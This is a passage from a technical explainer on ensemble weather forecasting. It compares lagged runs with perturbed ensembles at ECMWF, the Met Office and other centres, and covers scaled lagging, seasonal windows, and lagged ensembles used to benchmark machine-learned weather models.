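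ECMWF then adds singular vectors, which are the perturbations that grow most over a chosen period, here 48 hours. If a small starting error x becomes Mx after 48 hours, the leading singular vector is the x with the largest ratio |Mx|/|x|, with size measured as energy. For example, suppose a starting error (a, b) becomes (a + 2b, b). An error of size 1 in the direction (0.38, 0.92) grows to 2.41, while an error of the same size at right angles to it shrinks to 0.41.

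ECMWF's model has about a billion variables, so 50 random perturbations could easily miss the directions in which errors grow fastest. The members would then agree even when the weather was hard to predict. ECMWF combines the 50 leading singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics in random proportions, adds others around tropical cyclones, and adjusts their overall size by experiment to give a suitable spread. The perturbed analyses represent errors that have grown in the recent past, while the singular vectors represent errors likely to dominate from about day 2. ECMWF keeps both because the perturbed analyses alone did not represent the starting uncertainty reliably enough.

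Finally, stochastic physics changes the model during the forecast. ECMWF varies 27 uncertain elements of processes such as convection, cloud and radiation. The changes follow random patterns, some with a typical size of 1,000 km that last about 3 days and others with a typical size of 3,000 km that last about 30 days.

### What older runs cannot sample

A perturbed ensemble represents the uncertainty that remains after the newest observations. Suppose yesterday's runs placed a low 300 km too far west, and this morning's observations fix its position to within 50 km. Perturbed members would start with the low somewhere within that 50 km. The older runs still have it too far west, so part of their disagreement with the newest run reflects uncertainty that the new observations have removed.

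The opposite problem occurs over ocean without new observations. Successive runs nearly coincide there, no matter how wrong they are, whereas the 50 perturbed analyses should differ widely. A lagged ensemble can therefore have its smallest spread where the analysis is most uncertain.

Perturbed ensembles depend on the centre's estimates of observation and model error, and if those estimates are too small, the members will be too close together. Lagged runs differ because observations corrected the model's state between one run and the next, so nobody has to estimate the size of the differences.

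### Fifty-one perturbed members against six recent runs

Buizza (2008), in *Comparison of a 51-member low-resolution (TL399L62) ensemble*, tested whether ECMWF's perturbed ensemble was better than one built from its latest high-resolution runs. The perturbed ensemble had a grid spacing of about 50 km and 62 levels. It used singular vectors and an earlier form of stochastic physics, but not yet an ensemble of analyses. The lagged ensemble had a grid spacing of about 25 km and 91 levels, and combined the newest run with those started 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 hours earlier.

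The test covered forecasts of the 500-hPa height on 213 days, from 1 April to 30 October 2006, over Europe and over the Northern Hemisphere between 20° and 80°N. Buizza did not correct or calibrate any of the forecasts. The high-resolution runs lasted only ten days, so beyond day 8 Buizza filled gaps in the lagged ensemble by reusing the last map from each run that had ended. Results at that range are therefore weaker evidence about lagging itself.

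Buizza calculated the lagged mean with equal weights and with weights estimated from 50 earlier days. The estimation started with the most accurate run and measured how much of the observed departure from climate each run accounted for, after removing whatever it had in common with the runs already counted. Unlike the earlier formula, this procedure did not directly minimise the error of the mean. The table shows the weights for the Northern Hemisphere, with the effective number of runs, 1/Σwᵢ², in the last column.

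| Lead time of newest run | Newest run | 12 h older | 24 h older | 36 to 60 h older, together | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 days | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 5 days | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| 7 days | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 2.9 |

The weights changed little when Buizza estimated them from other 50-day periods. Even at ten days, the newest run had more than half the weight.

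The equally weighted lagged mean had a larger error than the newest run alone until day 6. Unequal weights greatly reduced its error, and the weighted mean was slightly more accurate than the perturbed ensemble's mean up to day 4. But at one and two days the weighted mean was the newest run, and at four days that run still had 91 per cent of the weight. The weighted mean's advantage at short range therefore came mostly from the finer grid, as Buizza recognised.

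The perturbed mean became more accurate than the lagged mean somewhere between day 4 and day 6. Buizza expresses differences in accuracy as hours of lead time, so a 24-hour advantage means that one system's seven-day forecast is as good as the other's six-day forecast. The difference between the two means was within 2 hours up to day 6 and about 6 hours afterwards.

The lagged ensemble had slightly more spread than the perturbed one up to day 2 and less after that. The perturbed ensemble's spread was closer to the error of its mean, especially after day 5. Its probabilities were also better at every lead time, with a gain of up to 24 hours in lead time in the medium range. Buizza measured this with the ranked probability skill score, the Brier skill score and the area under the ROC curve.

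The lagged probabilities used equal weights. Unequal weights removed too much of the variety among the runs, as in the earlier wind example, which made the probabilities worse at short range. With the day-4 weights, an event forecast by all five older runs but not the newest would get a probability of only 9 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if every run counted equally.

Leaving out the two oldest runs made both the ensemble mean and the probabilities worse. The remaining four runs were more accurate on average, but their spread was too small. The 48- and 60-hour-old runs received almost no weight individually, but the variety they added improved the equally weighted ensemble.

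### How much came from the number of members

A 51-member ensemble might beat a six-member one just because it is larger, so Buizza also built a six-member perturbed ensemble from the unperturbed run and five randomly chosen perturbed members. Its probabilities were better than those of the lagged ensemble up to day 8 over the Northern Hemisphere and up to day 6 over Europe, so the advantage over these ranges cannot come from having more members.

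The number of members mattered more at longer range. By day 10, the full perturbed ensemble was about 36 hours ahead of its six-member version, a larger gap than any between the full ensemble and the lagged runs. At that range, six lagged runs were at least competitive with six perturbed members, presumably because being a day or two older matters less in a ten-day forecast.

The lagged runs' finer grid complicates the comparison. In single forecasts, it gave an advantage of just under 6 hours at day 6. Even so, the six perturbed members did better at shorter lead times, so a comparison at equal resolution would probably have favoured them more strongly. The lagged runs caught up beyond day 8, but it is unclear whether this was because their age no longer mattered or because they had the better model.

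Six lagged runs of the coarser model would have answered that question. Buizza considered such an ensemble but did not report its results, because the coarser runs were less accurate than the high-resolution ones. The study therefore isolates the effect of lagging less clearly than it shows which of ECMWF's available sets of forecasts was better.

Buizza also warns that the results might differ for rain, temperature or wind near the ground, or for lagged runs with a much finer grid. The 500-hPa height varies smoothly over large distances, so doubling the resolution is likely to improve forecasts of it less than forecasts of local rain.

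### Two Scandinavian storms

Buizza then examined two severe storms. The first, Gudrun, killed at least 11 people in Sweden and Denmark in January 2005 and left more than 400,000 homes in southern Sweden without power. ECMWF's models were coarser then, so Buizza reran the Gudrun forecasts at the 2006 resolutions. The second storm struck Scandinavia on 27 October 2006.

The table compares forecasts of sea-level pressure over a region that includes Scandinavia and the Baltic. The second and third columns show how many forecasts had a smaller root-mean-square error than the newest high-resolution run.

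| Storm and lead time | Perturbed members (of 50) | Older runs (of 5) | More accurate mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005, 48 hours | 2 | 0 | Perturbed |
| January 2005, 96 hours | 1 | 0 | Lagged |
| October 2006, 48 hours | 3 | 0 | Perturbed |
| October 2006, 96 hours | 4 | 0 | Perturbed |

In the 96-hour forecast for January 2005, the newest high-resolution run had an error of 5.8 hPa, compared with 8.4 hPa for the unperturbed run on the coarser grid. Both started from the same analysis, so the finer grid is a likely reason the lagged mean was better. In the 48-hour forecast for October 2006, the perturbed mean was better, with an error of 2.5 hPa compared with 3.6 hPa for the lagged mean.

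Across the four forecasts, 10 of the 200 perturbed members (5 per cent) beat the newest high-resolution run, while none of the 20 older runs did. This difference is weak evidence against the older runs, because at the same rate only one of them would be expected to beat it. The larger ensemble had many more chances to include a good forecast, but nobody could have identified that forecast beforehand.

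### The limits of lagged runs

Buizza's results illustrate several limits of most lagged ensembles. The table lists them and shows which also apply to perturbed ensembles based on one model.

| Limit | Cause | Symptom | Remedy | Shared by a perturbed ensemble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal ages | Errors in older runs have had longer to grow | The plain mean is worse than the newest run | Fewer runs or unequal weights | No |
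| Few members | Few recent runs reach the valid time | Coarse probabilities; missed rare events | Nearby grid points, or several members per start | Only if it is small |
| Correlated errors | Each analysis builds on the previous forecast | Averaging gains little; runs repeat a mistake | Longer intervals between runs | Partly, through the common analysis |
| Shared model faults | All runs use the same model | Every run has the same bias or misses the same event | Bias correction or other models | Yes, though stochastic physics may help |
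| Too little spread | Similar starting states and shared model faults | The outcome falls outside the runs too often | Longer lags or calibration | Often, but the centre can enlarge its perturbations |

Even a seasonal ensemble loses accuracy at the start of the forecast if its members start at different times. In *Forecast error dynamics in a coupled ocean-atmosphere prediction system*, Pena and Toth (2008) examined 23 years of American El Niño forecasts, each with 15 members started at different times during the previous month. The initial error of the ensemble mean was usually larger than it would have been if all the members had started together. ECMWF notes in its newsletter that staggered starts also make calibration harder, because each member needs a correction for its own lead time.

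Perturbed members are all the same age, but each is less accurate on average than the unperturbed run. Suppose the analysis has an error variance of σ², and the centre adds an independent perturbation with the same variance. The perturbed state then has an error variance of 2σ², so its typical error is 1.41 times that of the analysis. An older run can therefore be more accurate than a perturbed member if its error has grown by less than 41 per cent. In Buizza's test, the older runs in the four-run set were about as accurate as the perturbed members, helped by their finer grid. The older runs in the six-run set were less accurate than the perturbed members until about a week ahead.

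Adding ever older runs cannot make a lagged ensemble as large as a perturbed one. In *Ensemble Generation for Seamless Prediction in the GEOS-S2S Forecast System*, Borovikov, Molod and colleagues (2026) note that lagging works only while the differences between runs are well below saturation, the point at which an old run differs from the present weather as much as a randomly chosen state does. Rescaling the differences avoids this limit but turns them into perturbations of a new starting state.

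**Correlated errors.** The members of a perturbed ensemble also share an error, because they all start near the same analysis. If that analysis misses a developing low, most members may miss it too. In a reliable ensemble, the perturbations are large enough to cover such mistakes, and the error correlation between two members is the 0.5 calculated earlier. The correlation is often higher between lagged runs that start close together in time.

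Ensemble members that run the same model share its faults. Stochastic physics can represent uncertainty in processes the model includes, but ECMWF's random changes vary around the standard values and cannot add a missing process. Using different models provides wider variety. In the 2021 comparison of lagged HRRR runs with the multi-model HREF, one participant wrote that the lagged forecasts "were all focused in on one solution that was only partially right".

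The HRRR can be too cool and dry near the ground, which may delay storms on hot afternoons. Wade and Jirak checked whether this fault explained the HREF's advantage. In 12 areas where storms formed without a cold or warm front nearby, the HRRR detected them about as well as the other models did, so the fault was not the explanation.

Deliberate perturbations do not guarantee enough spread. Palmer reports that without singular vectors, ECMWF's ensemble would be strongly underdispersive, even with its ensemble of analyses, and would be more like the Met Office and American ensembles. But a centre can increase the size of its perturbations and test the result, whereas someone combining unaltered lagged runs can only choose different runs or widen the distribution afterwards.

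### Newer comparisons

The systems that Buizza compared no longer exist. According to ECMWF's *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*, an upgrade in June 2023 refined the ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km, matching the single high-resolution forecast. In May 2026, ECMWF also removed the duplication between that forecast and the ensemble's unperturbed run. Lagged ECMWF runs therefore no longer have the finer grid that was their main advantage over the perturbed members in the 2006 test.

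In other comparisons, a perturbed ensemble does not always outperform a lagged one. *Comparison of the HRRR Time-Lagged Ensemble to Formal CAM Ensembles* (Jirak, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) tested lagged HRRR runs against the HRRRE, a nine-member perturbed ensemble with the same model configuration. The lagged sets combined the four latest hourly runs, with or without two more from 6 and 12 hours earlier. Over five weeks, participants in a spring forecasting experiment rated how well each ensemble's 12 UTC forecasts matched reports of severe weather.

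The lagged sets often received higher ratings than the HRRRE, but both were rated below the HREF. On 15 May 2018, the HRRRE placed its highest probabilities of rotating storms over the north-eastern United States too far north, while the lagged runs perhaps placed theirs best. On 1 May the lagged forecast was overconfident, but its high probabilities matched the reports over Kansas well.

This comparison avoids the difference in model configuration that complicated Buizza's test, but the ensembles still made their analyses differently. The HRRRE's hourly analyses began only at 03 UTC, nine hours before the forecasts, so its starting states may have been worse. The hourly lags also reduced accuracy less than ECMWF's 12-hour lags did. Subjective ratings from one spring are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that careful perturbations may not make up for an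 ensemble's other weaknesses.

Roberts and colleagues found the opposite in 2019, when the 18-member Warn-on-Forecast ensemble beat four lagged HRRR runs at small scales. Its advantage was greatest in the first hours of the forecast and in runs started later in the day, when storms had usually formed and radar data were more useful. The four cases in which it had the largest advantage often involved lines of storms that were growing or bowing outwards. The lagged runs tended to predict storms that covered too little area, were poorly organised and moved too slowly. The Warn-on-Forecast system also took in radar data more often and with a more advanced method, so its advantage did not come from perturbations alone.

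In *Lagged ensemble vs burst sampling strategy for initializing sub-seasonal forecasts*, Vitart (2020) examined how a lagged ensemble could match one with a single starting time for forecasts several weeks ahead. At the time, ECMWF ran 51 members every Monday and Thursday. Vitart used a large set of past forecasts to test smaller ensembles that started every day, combining the members from several days. These members were also perturbed, so the test measured the effect of combining runs of different ages rather than of replacing perturbations with older runs.

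Beyond the first week, the daily ensemble needed at least 20 members a day to match the existing Monday and Thursday forecasts, and it worked best when it combined runs from three days. This gave it 60 members, compared with 51 in the existing ensemble, so the extra members compensated for the older starts. The daily system would have run 140 members a week instead of 102, but it would also have provided a new forecast every day. At longer lead times, fewer members per day were enough, and the best number of days to combine increased. Lagging was more useful in the tropics than in the northern extratropics, especially in the first two weeks.

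ECMWF eventually chose a larger ensemble than either. Since June 2023 it has produced a 46-day forecast every day from 100 perturbed members and one unperturbed run.

### The case for lagging

The main reason to use older runs is to save computing. In Buizza's comparison, halving the time step and the grid spacing in both directions would multiply the computing by about eight. Increasing the levels from 62 to 91 raises this to about twelve. By this rough estimate, the 51 perturbed members took as much computing as four high-resolution runs, whereas the lagged ensemble reused runs that ECMWF needed anyway.

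A centre without the computing power to run many members at full resolution has to choose between detail and variety. Older runs provide some variety without a coarser grid, which is especially useful when mountains or small storms control the rain. In *Cloud-resolving time-lagged rainfall ensemble forecasts for typhoons in Taiwan*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied three rainy typhoons that struck Taiwan between 2012 and 2015, using a model with a 2.5-km grid that was started every six hours and ran out to eight days. Three cases are too few to establish how reliable the probabilities are, but they show that lagging can extend such detailed forecasts well beyond the next day.

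Lagged runs also have physically consistent states, because the model has produced them. Artificial perturbations can disturb the balance between wind and pressure or create features that would not occur in the atmosphere. ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* gives an example from 17 February 2023, when some perturbed members started with two centres for Tropical Cyclone Freddy.

This could happen because, before the 2026 upgrade, ECMWF added the whole difference a − z̄, including its small-scale details, to each member's starting state. If a member had the cyclone slightly away from its position in the newest analysis, the shift added a second centre at the analysed position without fully removing the member's own. The filter now leaves out these small scales, which prevents the false second centre. An older run is not shifted, so it keeps a single cyclone, although it may put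 it in the wrong place.

Lagging is most useful where no perturbed ensemble exists. Borovikov and colleagues point out that singular vectors require a linearised version of the model or a long history of forecasts. Breeding, which repeatedly runs the model to find growing errors, takes substantial extra computing. A small centre may have none of these resources, and a new machine-learned model may have no tested perturbations.

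*Coupled Ocean-Atmosphere Dynamics in a Machine Learning Earth System Model* uses lagged runs because finding good perturbations would have required much tuning and experiment. Lagging also avoids giving one model better-designed perturbations than another, so *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* uses it to compare models that originally produced only single forecasts.

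## Combining lagged runs with perturbed members

Centres that perturb their forecasts often also pool members from several starting times. In the American REFS, for example, half the members start six hours earlier than the rest.

One reason to combine lagged runs with perturbed members is that it spreads out the computing. A centre that wants 18 members every six hours can start them all together or start three every hour. The total computing is the same, but the hourly schedule avoids a large peak in demand and gives users new forecasts every hour. A forecaster who accepts starts from the past 12 hours instead of the past six also has 36 members without any extra computing.

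### An hourly ensemble for the United Kingdom

Until March 2019, the Met Office started 12 members of MOGREPS-UK, a perturbed ensemble with a 2.2-km grid, every six hours. It then switched to starting three members every hour and pooling those from the last six hours to make 18 (Porson, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *Recent upgrades to the Met Office convective‐scale ensemble*).

Lagging keeps the average age of this ensemble steady. Ignoring delivery time, its members are always between 0 and 5 hours old, with an average of 2.5 hours. The old ensemble also averaged 2.5 hours over a cycle, but its members were all new at the start and all five hours old by the last hour. A comparison at the start of a cycle would favour the old ensemble, because all 12 of its members would be new, compared with only three of the lagged ensemble's 18.

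The different starting times also add small-scale variety. The old version took its perturbations from the Met Office's coarser global ensemble, and small-scale differences had to develop during the forecast. According to the Met Office's *Improvements to the UK ensemble* (2019), the new version still takes its large-scale differences from the global ensemble, in the starting states and at the edges of the UK model's area. But each hour's members start from a new high-resolution analysis, so members from different hours differ in small-scale detail from the outset.

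Porson and colleagues found that the new ensemble had about 5 to 10 per cent more spread in summer and winter. Its ranked probability scores were better at all lead times, with the largest gains in the first few hours. The Met Office reported better short-range forecasts of rain and visibility, but temperature forecasts could be slightly worse in the first few hours, when temperature errors grow quickly.

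The lagged ensemble needed its extra members to match or beat the old one at every lead time, so the improvement does not show that 12 lagged members would beat 12 new ones. The upgrade also used more computing because it raised the number of members started every six hours from 12 to 18 and the forecast length from 54 to 120 hours, which multiplied the total forecast hours by about 3.3. Lagging made this larger ensemble easier to schedule, but the Met Office still had to compute most of its members as new runs.

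Extending the window beyond six hours requires no extra computing, and Porson and colleagues found that it brought small but statistically significant improvements, in most cases larger than the gains from using nearby grid points as extra members. This agrees with earlier month-long trials in summer and winter, reported in *The Met Office convective‐scale ensemble, MOGREPS‐UK* (2017), which compared a larger area, a finer grid and more members. Adding members helped most, particularly for rain.

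The lagged ensemble has since become the only input to the Met Office's website and app forecasts between 12 hours and 4.5 days ahead, according to *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office* (Mylne, 2025). Mylne also says that ensembles of this kind still have too little spread. The Met Office planned to refine the grid to 1.5 km from 2026 and make the ensemble its main UK model. Its *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview*, which describes the 2026 upgrade, lists new cloud physics and new stochastic perturbations for the ensemble. It lists no change to the grid, the number of members or the six-hour window, so the 18-member arrangement was probably still in place afterwards.

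### Turning old forecast errors into perturbations

Older runs can also supply the perturbations for a new ensemble. Ebisuzaki and Kalnay proposed this in 1991 as scaled lagged average forecasting, which Kalnay's chapter *Ensemble forecasting* explains.

Let a be the present analysis, and let fⱼ be the forecast for the present time from the run that started j intervals ago. The difference fⱼ − a is an estimate of that run's error now, with the analysis standing in for the truth. The forecaster divides this difference by j, then adds it to the analysis and subtracts it from the analysis to get two new starting states:

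a + (fⱼ − a)/j and a − (fⱼ − a)/j.

The model then runs forward from each. Dividing by j assumes that errors grow in proportion to a run's age, which is roughly true for the first two or three days.

Suppose the midnight analysis at the example site has a wind of 6 m/s. The table shows how three older runs would provide six perturbed starting values. The numbers are invented, and a real perturbation would cover every variable at every grid point.

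| Older run | Its forecast for midnight | Difference from analysis | Divided by | New starting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 6.4 m/s | +0.4 | 1 | 6.4 and 5.6 m/s |
| 12:00 | 5.0 m/s | −1.0 | 2 | 5.5 and 6.5 m/s |
| 06:00 | 5.1 m/s | −0.9 | 3 | 5.7 and 6.3 m/s |

The unperturbed analysis brings the total to seven members. Scaling largely removes the main defect of plain lagging, the lower accuracy of the older members, because all seven forecasts start at midnight and the perturbations are similar in size. The method also needs fewer old runs, since each one provides two members. Ebisuzaki and Kalnay found that these ensembles performed better than plain lagged ones in the American global model. The disadvantage is the extra computing, because the centre has to run the model again from every new starting state.

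Adding and subtracting each perturbation also centres the ensemble on the analysis. In a plain lagged set, the older runs may all be wrong in the same direction. Toth and Kalnay (1995), in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method*, use a travelling low to explain why such pairs improve the mean. They assume that an error v in the low's position follows a scaled version of Lorenz's growth equation,

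dv/dt = av(1 − v),

where a is now the growth rate and 1 is the largest possible error. Suppose the analysis has an error of 0.10, and a pair of perturbations changes this to 0.15 and 0.05. By the time a very small error would have grown tenfold, the unperturbed forecast has an error of 0.53. The pair have errors of 0.64 and 0.34, so their mean has an error of 0.49. The mean is better because the larger error slows down sooner as it approaches the limit.

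Pairing opposite perturbations works only if they resemble a real error in the analysis. If the analysis has a low in the right place, moving it in both directions makes both members worse and can make their mean worse too. To test whether the pairing mattered, Toth and Kalnay replaced the pairs with the same number of independent perturbations, adjusted to average zero. The ensemble mean then improved on the unperturbed forecast by less than two-thirds as much.

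The American centre chose breeding instead of scaled lagging when it introduced its ensemble in December 1992. Toth and Kalnay report that bred perturbations grew faster than scaled lagged ones, by a factor of about 1.6 a day. The centre still used plain lagging to enlarge the ensemble, combining bred members with runs up to two days old for a total of 14 forecasts a day. By 1995 it was making 17 new forecasts a day but had 46 that reached two weeks ahead, so most of the 46 must have come from earlier days.

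### Scaled lagging in regional and seasonal models

Scaled lagging is convenient for regional models, which need a global forecast to supply the weather at their edges. The same earlier global runs can perturb both the starting state and the edges, which keeps them consistent. HIRLAM's *SLAF in HarmonEPS* describes how a group of European weather services uses the method in a regional ensemble. A service needs to fetch only one global forecast from ECMWF and keep the previous ones, which takes much less data transfer than fetching a global ensemble.

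The first version used the difference between the newest global forecast and each older one, multiplied by a positive or negative factor. The members formed two clusters, one for each sign. HIRLAM attributes the clustering to bias that grows with lead time, which adds the same drift to every difference.

Overlap between the differences probably also contributed. The change over 12 hours includes the change over the last six hours, so the two perturbations resemble each other even without bias. If successive six-hour revisions are uncorrelated and equally large, the correlation is 0.71 between the changes over 6 and 12 hours, and 0.89 between those over 24 and 30 hours.

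HIRLAM solved the problem by basing each perturbation on the difference between two successive forecasts six hours apart. These differences contain less drift and do not overlap, and most of the clustering disappeared. Lags of 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 hours give ten perturbed members. In HIRLAM's example, the factor falls from 1.75 for the shortest lag to 0.9 for the longest, because differences between older forecasts have had longer to grow. Users have to retune these factors when the global model changes. They also need to check the first hour of the forecast, because the method does not restore the balance between variables such as temperature and humidity.

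NASA's seasonal system uses a related method with much longer intervals. Borovikov and colleagues take differences between pairs of analyses from the past month, 1 to 10 days apart, and add them in scaled form to a single starting state. Two states with climatological variance U and correlation ρ have a difference with variance 2(1 − ρ)U. To give every perturbation a size of ε climatological standard deviations, they multiply the difference by

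ε/√[2(1 − ρ)].

With ε = 0.1, this factor in the atmosphere falls to about 0.07 after a week and then stays nearly constant. Dividing by age would keep shrinking the perturbations after the differences had stopped growing. Varying the interval also produces different kinds of perturbation. One-day differences have the scale of individual weather systems, while five-day differences resemble patterns that span an ocean and a continent. The system starts forecasts every five days, so it combines these perturbations with ordinary lagging.

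### Why old starts cost less at long range

An older start is worth including if the extra members reduce random error by more than their age increases it. A simple model shows how this depends on lead time. Suppose each start makes the best use of its information and supplies m reliable, interchangeable members. Let V be the squared error that would remain in the mean of an unlimited number of members from the newest start, and let V + R be the same quantity for the previous start. The mean of the m newest members has a squared error of

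V(1 + 1/m).

Pooling them equally with m members from the previous start gives

V + R/4 + (2V + R)/(4m).

The pooled mean is therefore better only if

R/V < 2/(m + 1).

With four members per start, adding an older start helps if its age raises V by less than 40 per cent. The limit falls to 9.5 per cent with 20 members and 3.9 per cent with 50. Suppose starting a day earlier raises V by 30 per cent in a short-range forecast but by only 1 per cent in a forecast for several weeks ahead. Adding yesterday's start would help the short-range forecast only if each start had five members or fewer, but it would help the longer-range forecast even with 100 members per start.

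Vitart and Takaya (2021), in *Lagged ensembles in sub‐seasonal predictions*, tested this with ECMWF forecasts started every day. The best window widened from two days of starts for week 2 to four days for week 4. As in Vitart's earlier test, lagging was more useful in the tropics than in the northern extratropics. It helped in the tropics even in the first week, but it needed more than 20 members a day in the northern extratropics. The lagged ensemble's forecasts of the Madden–Julian oscillation were slightly worse than those of ECMWF's twice-weekly ensemble during the first 10 days and no worse after that.

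Vitart and Takaya also simulated the trade-off with random numbers and got broadly the same results. A centre could therefore use such a simulation to choose a window before running a large set of test forecasts.

Starting a forecast every day helps even users who never combine the runs. When forecasts started only on Mondays and Thursdays, the latest one available on a Sunday was already three days old. In *The next extended-range configuration for IFS Cycle 48r1*, Vitart, Balmaseda and colleagues tested daily forecasts over 20 winters with 11 members. The daily forecasts raised the skill score at day 15 from 0.22 to 0.35 for the positive phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation.

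Combining three days of starts from ECMWF's present daily ensemble gives about 300 members. Because each start already has so many members, adding yesterday's can improve the mean only where R is less than about 2 per cent of V. The much larger sample may still help in estimating the probability of rare events, a benefit that the error of the mean does not measure.

### Seasonal ensembles built over days or weeks

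Seasonal forecasters can use much wider windows. GloSea5, a Met Office seasonal system, combined all its forecasts from the previous three weeks into 42 members, two from each day. Much of the predictability several months ahead comes from slow changes in the ocean, and a three-week-old run contains most of that information.

The best window depends on what the forecast is for. Chen, Wang and Kumar (2013) studied it in the American CFSv2 by adding older and older starts and measuring the effect on seasonal averages of sea-surface temperature, rain and the height of the 200-hPa surface. In the El Niño study, Trenary and colleagues found that the best window reached its full eight days, or 32 members at four starts a day, only at lead times beyond 60 days. At a lead time of 30 days, the best window held four members.

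They also used their fitted error formula to estimate how well the ensemble would have performed if all its members had started together, by shrinking the interval between starts towards zero. Up to about 30 members, the same-day and lagged ensembles had nearly equal errors. With more members, the same-day ensemble stopped improving, while the lagged ensemble's error slowly rose. At its best size, the lagged ensemble had an error close to that estimated for an unlimited number of same-day members.

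Starting all the CFSv2 members together would therefore have improved these forecasts by almost nothing, and it would have required much more computing at once. This conclusion is an extrapolation, because CFSv2 did not provide a same-day ensemble to test. El Niño is also unusually predictable, and Trenary and colleagues warn that the best window may differ for other quantities.

They suggest, but did not test, that windows longer than eight days might suit probability forecasts, because the error of the mean rises so slowly that the members remain nearly interchangeable.

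### Correcting older members with new observations

By the time a centre issues a lagged forecast, it can already compare the older members' predictions with observations from the past days or weeks. If a run's errors persist, its recent error can help correct the rest of its forecast. Thorarinsdottir, Schuhen and Lenkoski (2020) applied this idea to GloSea5 in *Trajectory adjustment of lagged seasonal forecast ensembles*.

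Let e be the latest known error of an ensemble mean, calculated as observation minus forecast, and e′ its error at a later lead time. They fitted the regression

e′ = α + βe + noise

to past forecasts, separately for each start and each pair of lead times, and added the predicted error to the forecast. For example, suppose last week was 1 °C warmer than a run had predicted, with α = 0 and β = 0.4. The correction then raises that run's forecast for the coming week by 0.4 °C. For later weeks β is smaller, and beyond some point the forecast stays unchanged.

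The test used weekly temperatures over land in and around Europe for the summers of 1993 to 2015. It included five starts between 1 May and 1 June, each with seven members. The seven-member mean from each start had a smaller error than a climatological forecast in the first two weeks, by 40 to 60 per cent in week one and 15 to 35 per cent in week two, but its error was 5 to 15 per cent larger from week three.

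Combining all five starts reduced the long-range error to about that of climatology. Leith's formula suggests that this was mostly due to averaging. If the members have no skill, the mean of seven should have a typical error 7 per cent larger than that of climatology, and the mean of 35 only 1.4 per cent larger. The older starts therefore reduced random error without necessarily adding information about the coming summer.

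The corrections improved the forecasts further, by as much as 10 per cent relative to climatology. Their effect lasted longer in July and August than in May and June. Corrections made in week 5 had no effect from week 7 onwards, whereas those made in week 10 helped until week 14. A regression with two coefficients is about as complex as 23 summers of data can support.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also corrected the climatological forecast in the same way, using only the previous week's temperature, which reduced its error by 5 to 10 per cent. The combined and corrected GloSea5 forecast was better than this corrected climatological forecast in weeks 6 and 7 but only about as good from week 8. Much of the benefit at longer range may therefore come from warm or cool spells that persist from one week to the next, which a forecaster can use without a seasonal model.

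Their results favour using only the newest few starts for the first two weeks ahead and all five after that. Adding climatology as an extra forecast improved the results slightly but consistently. In real use, the corrections would be slightly out of date, because the temperature data used for verification arrive about five days late.

Another approach is to add to the newest ensemble only the older members that best match the conditions observed when the newest run starts. Asia Research News' *Institute of Industrial Science, The University of Tokyo and George Mason University* describes this method, developed by Daisuke Tokuda and Paul Dirmeyer. They tested it on past forecasts of daily maximum temperature over North America from four forecasting systems. It improved forecasts for one to five weeks ahead in all four, and reduced errors by up to about 10 per cent in some regions.

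That figure is for the regions that improved most, so the typical gain was presumably smaller. A match on one day can be luck, as it can when forecasters weight short-range members by their latest errors. The method is more plausible for temperature several weeks ahead, because the state of the land surface can affect the weather for weeks.

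## Using lagged ensembles to score weather models

Researchers can also combine lagged runs to compare models, because an archive of single forecasts is enough to test how well a model represents uncertainty. Machine-learned weather models created the need for this test. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, two leading models of 2023, produced one forecast from each starting state, and their developers judged them mainly by the errors in those forecasts. A model can reduce these errors without adding any information about the weather.

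### Why single-forecast errors can mislead

If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, the squared error counts the mistake twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the forecast put it. A forecast with a weak, blurred storm often scores better. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to temper its forecasts, much as Hoffman and Kalnay did with a regression filter.

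Suppose two models contain the same information about the noon wind, and the predictable and unpredictable parts of that wind each have a standard deviation of 2 m/s. The smooth model forecasts only the predictable part. Each run of the sharp model adds its own random variation, also with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. If everything is normally distributed, a single sharp run has a typical error of 2.83 m/s, compared with 2.00 m/s for a smooth run.

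If each model is run nine times with the same information, the smooth runs are identical, so their CRPS equals their average absolute error, 1.60 m/s. The sharp runs cover the range of possible winds and have a CRPS of 1.13 m/s. The sharp model's CRPS is therefore 29 per cent lower, although the smooth model has the lower single-forecast error by the same margin.

These figures use a version of the CRPS that leaves out each member's zero distance from itself when averaging the distances between members. The usual version gives better scores to small ensembles with little spread. For the four noon winds and an observation of 9 m/s, the correction lowers the CRPS from 0.625 to 0.333 m/s.

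### The centred lagged ensemble

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to real models in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*. Let x(t, s) be the forecast for valid time t from a run with initial time s. Their ensemble consists of

x(t, s − kh), for k = −M, …, M,

where s is now the nominal initial time. They chose h = 12 hours and M = 4, which gives nine members. For a five-day forecast nominally started at midnight on 10 January, the runs start between 8 and 12 January and have lead times of seven to three days.

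Four of the nine runs start after the nominal time, so nobody could have used this ensemble to forecast on 10 January. That is acceptable in a test on past weather, and centring the runs keeps their average lead time at five days. Brenowitz and colleagues weighted the runs equally. They knew unequal weights would give better forecasts but wanted a test that needed no tuning for each model.

At day 2, the shortest lead time with a complete set of runs, the newest run starts at the valid time. If a model starts from ERA5 and the test also uses ERA5 as the truth, that run has no error. Scores at the shortest lead times therefore overstate every model's skill.

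The lagged test needs far less data than a test with an ordinary ensemble, because each run can serve in nine different ensembles. Brenowitz and colleagues estimate that one member's forecasts of a single variable, for 600 starting times, take up 70 gigabytes, which is all the lagged test needs. Fifty members would take up 3.5 terabytes, which would take about four days to download at the 10 megabytes per second they got from one public archive.

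### What the test found

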